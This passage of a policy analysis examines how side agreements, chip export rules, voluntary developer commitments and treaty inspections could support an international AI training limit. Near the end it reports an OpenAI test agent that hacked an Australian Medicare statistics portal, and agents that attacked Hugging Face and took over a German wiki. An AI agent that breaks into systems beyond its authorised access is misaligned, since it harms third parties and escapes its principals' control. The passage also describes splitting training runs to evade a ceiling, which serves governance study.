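The American reporting rule covers promises that the government makes, but not contracts between companies, even those that governments helped to shape. One of the closest existing parallels to a side agreement on AI is such a contract. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with close ties to the Emirati government. An "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" accompanied the investment. It seems to have been meant mainly to convince the United States that American technology would be safe in the UAE and would not reach China.

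### What Microsoft and G42 promised

Despite the agreement's name, no government appears to be a party to it. Microsoft describes it as a binding agreement between itself and G42, which the companies developed "in close consultation with both the UAE and U.S. governments". If G42 broke it, Microsoft could presumably sue, but neither government could unless the text gives it that right. The companies don't appear to have published the text.

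The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI as the subjects the agreement covers. It adds that American lawmakers and national security officials had direct input. Both claims come from an interested party and leave much unspecified.

| Subject | What is public | What Microsoft's announcement and the embassy's account leave open |
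|---|---|---|
| Security | The companies promise "world-class best practices" | Which standard G42 must meet, and against what kind of attacker |
| Export controls | Both companies promise to obey American and international trade law | What happens to the chips or the investment after a breach |
| Customer checks | G42 later began a pilot scheme to track who uses its American chips | Which customers the agreement obliges the companies to refuse |
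| Audits | Microsoft staff have visited G42's sites | Who must inspect, how often, and who receives the findings |

The best independent account is *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. It draws on a data centre tour and interviews with officials and executives in late 2024. The Emirati embassy suggested some of the meetings. Company representatives told the visitors that the centre's security matched normal American commercial standards. The visitors found no evidence against this, but they doubted whether commercial security would be enough against thieves working for a state.

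G42 also said it had cut its ties with China. It told the visitors that it had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion of Chinese hardware, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. A G42 representative admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value. The company had also sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms, but CSIS cites a Bloomberg report that these went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42 and also oversees Lunate.

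G42 had already spent the money on the hardware it scrapped, so scrapping it is weaker evidence of the company's intentions than the price suggests. Removing it was still useful, because Huawei equipment that is no longer in a data centre can't leak anything from it. The share transfer is less reassuring because the same official could presumably reverse it.

The exchange worked for both sides at first. G42 got Microsoft's money and cloud services, and Microsoft got a minority stake, a seat on G42's board and a large customer. The United States got the removal of Chinese equipment and a promise to follow its rules. In late 2024 it reportedly approved the export of advanced Nvidia chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates. This approval gave Washington more influence than the contract did, because Washington could refuse the next export. Microsoft is a less reliable enforcer than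 Washington because it profits when G42 grows and answers to two governments that may want different things.

The public terms of the agreement do not limit training. G42 had already helped build Jais, a large language model for Arabic, and Microsoft announced that it would offer the model to its customers.

### More chips, and an unusual condition

In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership", which includes a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. American officials approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia that year, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived.

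Even that first allowance is large by the standards of the MIRI draft. If each chip were only as fast as the H100 in the earlier example, 35,000 of them together would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about eight hours. Where the chips are and who uses them therefore matter to a training agreement, even though the American rules weren't written to limit training.

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most generous exemptions from export licensing. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud division Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI could now obtain the most advanced AI chips without a licence. Exporters still need a licence to send these chips to anyone else in the country. The department justified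 the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there.

Those reasons would make it harder to use the chips to enforce a training limit. If the chips are the UAE's reward for military help, cutting them off after a forbidden training run would also put that help at risk. An American president might then prefer to overlook the run, and the UAE can foresee this.

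The rule also includes a 17-word clause that puzzled export control specialists. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), the special status of G42 and Core42 ends in April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department renews it. Nobody outside the department seems to know what becoming an American company would involve, but it could mean registering in a US state or selling a majority of the shares. The UAE might have to choose between access to the chips and control of the company it hoped would make it a major force in AI. Leicht's warning about suppliers that raise their prices applies here too, since the US could make supply depend on a change of ownership.

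A future administration may also want to revisit the terms, because the rule promises favourable treatment for chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. Whether or not her suspicions are right, a benefit that looks like a favour to one president's associates is poorly suited to a ten-year promise.

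The latest approvals are much larger. On 23 November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company. A week later Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. The Wall Street Journal notes that the United States had earlier blocked large exports to the Gulf for fear that the chips would end up in China. Keeping most of Qatar's chips in American-owned data centres is one way to address that fear, and would make a later cut-off easier.

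Other governments can read the published rules but usually can't see individual licences. The chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee can publish licensing data under an American export control law, and Brian Mast did so for China. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reported that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips there between December 2025 and May 2026, and that officials had approved 879,868. Many of the approved chips had not shipped. Licence data would give the parties to a training agreement an upper limit on legal exports, but they would still need to find out where the chips were.

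### Tracking chips, and joining Pax Silica

G42 is testing a system it calls a Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy describes it as real-time monitoring that uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster of American chips and confirm that only authorised customers have access. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, welcomed the system and called it voluntary. If it works as described, it could provide much stronger evidence than a promise to screen customers.

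So far, though, the public description of the system comes from governments and a company that want the chip trade to grow. The system reports to "US partners", and would have to report to others before it could reassure China or any other member of a training agreement. It would also need to distinguish training from ordinary use, because an authorised customer can still carry out a forbidden training run.

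The UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration on 14 January 2026. Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative on economic security, including the supply of computing power and critical minerals. Japan, South Korea, Britain and the Netherlands are among its participants. Such declarations are usually only political promises. This one sets no limit on training, and China, whose participation any effective limit would need, isn't part of it. But several participants supply chips or the machines for making them. If they ever decided to withhold chips from states that broke a training limit, they would already have a place to discuss it, though they would first have to agree on that purpose, which the declaration doesn't cover.

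### Letting government testers in

The most common assurance from a developer to its own government is a promise to let officials test its models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements, so the British government could also learn from the tests. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to stop a release.

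The terms of model reviews can change easily, as they did before President Trump signed an order on them in June 2026. PPC Land reports that a draft would have given the government 90 days to review the most capable models, while the signed version gave it 30. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the earlier text and didn't want to get in the way of the American lead in AI. The signed order kept the reviews voluntary.

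Tests of this kind can show that a model is good at hacking or that its safeguards fail. They show much less about how many operations were used to train it, and nothing about models that a developer never submits. Under a training agreement, they might help members decide whether the limit on training computation is set at the right level, but they could hardly show that everyone is complying with it.

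### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised to

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, with controls against hacking and against biological and chemical threats,
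- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work,
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and
- put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole process.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out. Microsoft, which gave the most formal assurance about AI in the Gulf, did not sign the accord, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the event.

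Foreign governments have no easy way to compare the results of the external audits, though these sound like the most useful promise for other states. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on the tests. The accord also sets no threshold at which a company must stop training. It says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but until that happens a company can leave without penalty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, has since argued that a single company breaking its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

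### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic had already gone further than the accord in one respect. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Alongside the essay, Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. OpenAI made a similar commitment.

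Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company. It said it can't tell the public everything, partly because details such as its computing power and training methods are commercially sensitive.

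A training agreement would need those details. A rival government won't believe Anthropic's own count of its operations, and Anthropic won't publish its training logs. An evaluator could read the logs and report only that a run stayed below the limit, which would keep most of their contents secret. The arrangement can also give outsiders information they wouldn't otherwise have. In November, for example, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

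The promise has weakened in practice, though. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but argues that neither gives them an employee's full access, because both have intellectual property to protect. A developer can also restrict or end this access. METR could then say so publicly, which would penalize the company somewhat, but it couldn't make the company restore access. A Chinese official may also see little reason to trust an American nonprofit that an American company invited.

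### What Anthropic proposed on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants American law to make developers slow down enough to proceed safely. He names five principles for regulation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises in more detail.

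1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed third party would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society were unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
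4. **Speed limits.** A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Officials could block the training or use of a model that reached a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

Amodei considered two ways to apply the last principle. A law could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or tie capability to safeguards. He prefers the second, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The cap on computing power would be closer to the MIRI draft and easier for foreigners to check.

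The speed limit is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Suppose a developer takes 120 days (an invented figure) to build each new model, with help from its latest one. A 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 75% if all work stopped during it. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would lengthen the same cycle by at most 12%.

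Anthropic also delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He denied that any safety or security incident had caused the delay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough.

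Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. It is hard to tell from outside how much Anthropic gave up. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a trick. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question, which is a good argument for having them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about earlier slowdowns to Fortune (2026), saying that the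 industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

The essay's proposals would make it harder to offer China chips as a side payment for cooperating. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety, but also to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese remote access to data centres. He expects these restrictions to preserve the American lead and give developers time to be careful. A Chinese government that sees them as an attempt to hold it back would want something other than chips in return for cooperating.

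### What OpenAI proposed the same day

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, under the names of Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise as safety methods improve and people's own capabilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is a *relaxation condition*, one that loosens a limit once it is met.

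OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ as it reads them in turn, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower perplexity is better. Unlike an operation count, perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms and data. Inspectors could monitor it during a training run and stop the run if it fell below a set threshold.

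Developers' perplexity figures would be difficult to compare. If one model treats a word as a single token with a probability of 1/4, and another splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, both give the whole word the same probability, but their perplexities per token are 4 and 2. A common test text and unit could fix this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also admitted that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but it calculates them with internal code that outsiders can't check.

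The proposal doesn't explain where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI does identify a real problem. When it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", it had no way to know whether its rivals were being equally careful. Two governments would face the same uncertainty. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future, but that statement gives little assurance until someone else can hold it to that choice.

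### What a training agreement could use

Only a few of these arrangements touch training at all.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What other states can see | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | The companies, and Washington indirectly through chip exports | Apparently the two companies | The announcement but not the text | Security and use of technology |
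| US–UAE chip rules | US Commerce Department | The same department | The rules, but few licences | Location and use of chips |
| Pax Silica | Probably nobody | Its signatories | The declaration and its members | Nothing about training |
| Government testing agreements | Nobody | The developer and the institute | Some test results | Nothing about training |
| White House Accord | Nobody | Its signatories | A one-page text | No ceiling, though it covers safety controls during training |
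| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, though they can publish or leave | The developer | Published findings | Nothing by themselves |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its own statements | The start of one training run |
| Anthropic's proposed law | American officials, if it passed | Congress | The law and some findings | Training without adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nobody named | Developers, by agreement | OpenAI's perplexity figures | Capability, if developers adopt them |

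Embedded evaluators seem to be the most useful source of evidence, provided that the other members help choose them and the developer can't dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. G42's tracking system might provide similar evidence about chips in a dependent state. Both already exist in some form, so negotiators could study them before relying on them. Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence. It shows that a leading developer will postpone a run for safety reasons when it chooses the date and length, but a government would want to know whether the developer would still do so if someone else chose them.

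Chip access is the best benefit to make conditional on training limits because a regulator can already withdraw it. For example, the Commerce Department could renew G42's status in April 2027 only if the company kept its training runs below an agreed limit and let inspectors confirm it. This might work for the UAE or Qatar, which want American chips badly. It would do little to restrain China, whose government has been willing to leave American chips in warehouses, and nothing to restrain American developers. A law like the one Amodei proposes would be more useful for American developers, since the United States would need some domestic power to stop a training run before it could promise another country that the run wouldn't happen.

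## Where governments, inspectors and developers fail to act for those they answer to

A president with the legal power to stop a training run would still depend on other people to exercise that power. To keep a promise to China that no American developer will exceed the training limit, he needs a regulator that looks for breaches, developers that report truthfully and a Congress that doesn't undo the arrangement. Each has its own interests and knows things he doesn't. A training agreement would contain a chain of such relationships between principals and agents.

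| Principal | Agent | What the agent knows and the principal doesn't | What the agent may gain by departing from instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and legislature | Executive | Secret intelligence, and private promises to other governments | A diplomatic success before an election, or a stronger AI industry |
| Member governments | Treaty body | What its inspectors found and how sure they are | Funding and access, if it avoids accusing a powerful member |
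| Treaty body | Inspectors | How thoroughly they looked | An easier visit, or a later job with the developer |
| Executive | National regulator | Which checks it skipped | Good relations with the industry it oversees |
| National regulator | Developer | The true operation count, and incidents that no outsider has noticed | A better model, sooner |

Bad news is easily lost when it has to pass through several organizations. Suppose that news of a forbidden training run must go from the developer to its regulator, then to the executive, the treaty body and the other members. If each of the four passes it on 80% of the time, the other members hear of the run only about 41% of the time.

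Oversight is probably weakest where the regulator relies on the developer, because the developer knows much more than the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do some of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

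### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer would gain *G* by training above the limit, inspectors would detect the run with probability *p*, and the penalty would be *F*. Cheating is then worth *G* − *pF* on average, and complying is worth 0. The developer complies if

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

If the gain is $2 billion and the chance of detection is 40%, the penalty must be at least $5 billion.

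A side agreement could weaken the penalty on a developer. If the government hosting the developer's data centres has promised to repay half of any penalty, a $10 billion penalty has only the effect of a $5 billion one. The host could make the repayment through a tax break or a generous defence contract, which outsiders might not recognise as repayment.

A developer also can't lose more than it has. If it can pay at most $3 billion, a larger fine wouldn't deter it any further, and the chance of detection has to rise to about 67% to deter cheating that would gain it $2 billion. If the host then repaid half of the $3 billion, the developer would lose only $1.5 billion when caught, so it would cheat even if detection were certain.

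Confiscating the gain would help a lot. If the authorities could make a developer delete the forbidden model and everything built from it, the developer would profit from cheating only if nobody noticed. The condition becomes *p* × *F* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*, and the penalty needed at a 40% chance of detection falls from $5 billion to $3 billion. But someone could keep a copy of the model, and the researchers would remember what they had learned.

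Inspectors may also penalise honest developers by mistake. If this happened to 5% of them, cheating would raise a developer's chance of being penalised only from 5% to 40%, and the penalty in the original example would have to be about $5.7 billion to deter it. An honest developer would then expect to lose about $290 million to mistaken penalties, which gives it a reason to lobby against joining. Better detection is therefore preferable to bigger fines, as long as it doesn't also produce more false accusations.

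The formula assumes that a developer acts as a single decision-maker who carefully weighs gains against penalties. An executive whose bonus depends on the next model, and who expects to leave before anyone discovers the run, may not care about a penalty that shareholders will pay. Other executives would comply without any penalty because they think the limit is right.

### A developer with two governments

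A developer based in one country with data centres in another has to satisfy both governments, much as Microsoft does under its agreement with G42. Economists call this *common agency*, after a 1986 paper by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston on how several principals each try to influence the same agent.

Suppose the home government wants the developer to keep to the limit and has set the penalty at $5 billion. The host government wants the forbidden run to go ahead and offers $1 billion of electricity for it. This raises the developer's gain from $2 billion to $3 billion, so the home government must raise the penalty to $7.5 billion to deter the run. The host can then offer a larger subsidy.

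Two governments that both want a training limit kept can still fail to enforce it, because each may leave the checking to the other. Bernheim and Whinston showed that principals who set an agent's incentives separately generally get a less efficient result than if they acted together. The exception is when acting together would let them do as well as if they could watch the agent. That exception probably wouldn't apply here, because developers may be able to hide training runs.

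Developers, unlike armies, can also move to a country with laxer rules, as Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed but Not Sealed*. They see some evidence of this in Europe, where Meta has withheld a model, though they don't claim that strict rules always drive companies away. But a developer with billions of dollars of chips in a host country can't leave quickly, which gives the host influence that it may use for or against the training limit.

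### Promises that a legislature can refuse

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. Governments look for terms they can all accept at one level, while at the other each government bargains for the domestic support it needs to ratify them. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this support a country's *win-set*, and a deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap.

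Suppose a dependent state will join a training agreement only if it gets at least 30,000 chips a year, and the US Congress will accept at most 40,000. Any number in between works. If an election lowers Congress's limit to 20,000, no deal is possible, even if the president and the dependent state's leader have already agreed on 35,000. Putnam called this *involuntary defection*, because the president wanted to keep the promise and couldn't. The dependent state still gets no chips, just as if the president had broken the promise deliberately.

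A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If Congress will accept no more than 31,000 chips, the president can truthfully say that a higher offer is impossible, and the other side has to settle close to its minimum. This gives presidents a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, and foreign governments can't easily tell when they are doing so.

The United States is an especially risky partner in this respect because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it. President Obama avoided a Senate vote on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by making it a political agreement, and President Trump left it in 2018. A president who wants to offer a side agreement must therefore choose between a treaty the Senate may reject and a promise a successor can easily drop. Any side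 payment in cash also depends on Congress, which controls federal spending.

Better drafting may not stop states from signing agreements and then failing to ratify them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied states that had done this with arms control agreements, using a database of 128 agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They found no statistically significant relationship between failure to ratify and the number of verification mechanisms, procedures for handling disputes, or whether an agreement was bilateral. If anything, states were slightly more likely to ratify agreements with more verification.

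The conclusion that domestic politics probably matters most rests on other studies and individual cases, since the database doesn't measure it. Negotiators also tend to drop terms they expect a legislature to refuse. The most unpopular designs may therefore never be signed, which would make design look less important than it is.

China's leaders don't face an independent legislature. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute Chinese delays to strategic calculation and to bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. The range of agreements that could win domestic approval may be just as narrow in China as in the United States, but foreigners have fewer ways to find out what it is.

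### Who inspects, and who hears about it

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked the trucks leaving it for missiles banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side's inspectors worked for the government that had the most to lose from a violation by the other side, so they had little reason to be lenient.

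Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined how common such arrangements are, using 99 verified compliance mechanisms in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. For each, they recorded whether the parties inspected one another, the treaty set up a new organisation, or an existing organisation did the work. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed the same 99 mechanisms in *Who Watches?* and give some of the raw counts.

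| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| A new or existing organisation | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

Chennery and colleagues found that organisations carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, in which inspectors look into a suspected violation, although organisations account for only 21% of all mechanisms. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. But all ten clauses that protect states' own surveillance, by satellite for example, are in bilateral treaties.

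This suggests that a training agreement with many members would need an organisation whose findings other countries believe, while the United States and China might also want to monitor each other directly under a side agreement.

The data are thin, though. Both teams worked at a two-day research event in April 2026, and they disagree on whether the mechanisms come from 33 treaties or 31. Several mechanisms often belong to the same treaty, so they aren't independent evidence. The counts describe how negotiators designed inspections and can't show which designs caught cheats. They also leave out agreements with no inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40% of regulated weapons in its wider set of 128 agreements have no oversight.

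AI also differs from the weapons in the database. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and that inspection methods would need constant revision. They also note that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector could multiply their income by joining a developer, which might make them reluctant to antagonize one.

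Inspectors can do their job well and still get no result, because other people decide what to do with their findings. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at the IAEA. Inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The agency can't impose penalties itself. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, including sanctions against a country it has promised to protect.

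A bilateral security assurance could prevent inspections even if the multilateral rules stay the same. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not requested formal challenge inspections of violators backed by a great power. They suggest automatic triggers, so that an unexplained jump in a data centre's activity would lead to an inspection without any government having to accuse another. A great power might still object to the triggers, but it would have to do so before it knew which of the states it protects would set them off.

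### When Beijing means it and Hebei doesn't

Even if China's leaders signed a training agreement and wanted to keep it, they would have to rely on provincial and city governments to enforce it. Those governments often want growth, investment and prestige more than compliance with national rules. A city whose best-known company is an AI developer might warn the company before an inspection or accept a false report from it.

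During China's campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their factories. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials.

Chinese regulators are also less independent than their titles suggest. They can act forcefully when the leadership backs them, as in 2020, when they halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. But a regulator that depends on political leaders for its power will find it hard to act against a project those leaders want.

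Developers could also try to evade the rules on their own. A company might buy smuggled chips, or train five models with 8 × 10^23 operations each, all below the MIRI ceiling, and combine them into one system with training totalling 4 × 10^24 operations. It isn't clear how well the combined system would perform, but an inspector who checked the runs one at a time would find nothing illegal.

The last of these problems applies just as much to the United States, where developers have the same incentives and often more chips. The local problem probably matters less there. States and counties compete for data centres with tax breaks, but federal officials can investigate a developer without a governor's help.

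Regulatory independence distinguishes the United States from other countries less than it used to. In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies that Congress had set up as independent to submit major regulations for White House review. The government also buys AI for its armed forces, so it has reasons to avoid ruining a supplier. American courts, journalists and opposition politicians make a cover-up harder, but they can do little about a classified project they haven't heard of.

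The Communist Party has committees inside many companies, which may give China an advantage in enforcing a limit that the leadership cared about, but these committees could equally help hide a training run that the leadership wanted. China's civilian nuclear industry is a more encouraging model because its regulators work under the Party but also have technical expertise and deal with international inspectors.

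### Ninety-seven days in Australia

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how slowly news can reach the people who make promises, though it was unrelated to any training limit. OpenAI was testing an internal AI agent, software that carries out tasks by itself, by having it research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

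Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November make it possible to follow the news from there.

| Who could have passed on the news | Period in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach | 19 June to about 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI's security team | About 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and other officials | 10 to about 19 September | 9 |
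| The prime minister's office | About 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI was itself a principal, the party its software was meant to act for, and the software did things the company says it never intended. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company found the breach only because it was reviewing old incidents after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, an American AI company.

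Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had then waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said OpenAI had not called a minister because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter.

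The government also lost time. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff then took until the following Tuesday to confirm the flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also promised to find out why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

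Suppose Australia had belonged to a training agreement and had promised to tell other members about serious AI incidents within 15 days. If the 15 days ran from the breach, the deadline would have passed on 4 July, more than two months before anyone in the Australian government had heard of the incident. If they ran from the day the government found out, Australia could have kept its promise even if the other members learned of the breach three months after it happened.

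The problem is worse for the country where the developer is based. If the United States had promised China that American AI systems would stay out of Chinese government networks, and the same software had entered one in June, American officials could have sincerely denied it in July. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September would help only if the American official using it knew what had happened.

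In another delay, OpenAI publicly discussed an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It has since become faster. KBC reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

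### Getting the truth to the people who need it

Fortune (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, rather than after 29 days. But it would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, and a developer that monitors less carefully would face a later deadline. A reporting duty therefore needs to be combined with a duty to monitor.

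Developers could also report directly to the treaty body at the same time as they report to their own governments. In the earlier example, news of an incident would then depend on two parties instead of four, and its chance of reaching the other members would rise from 41% to 64%. Governments will dislike having an international body learn of a breach as soon as they do, and details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. A short first notice giving only the date, the kind of incident and the country affected would reduce that danger. Each member would have to write the reporting duty into its own law, since companies aren't parties to treaties.

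Independent inspectors raise the chance of detection. MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements describes inspectors who examine logs of what a data centre's chips have done and rerun some of the work on hardware that both sides trust. A national champion can pressure a local regulator more easily than an inspector from the treaty body. Paying inspectors better and banning them from working for developers for some years after they leave would help, though the ban might put off people the inspectorate needs.

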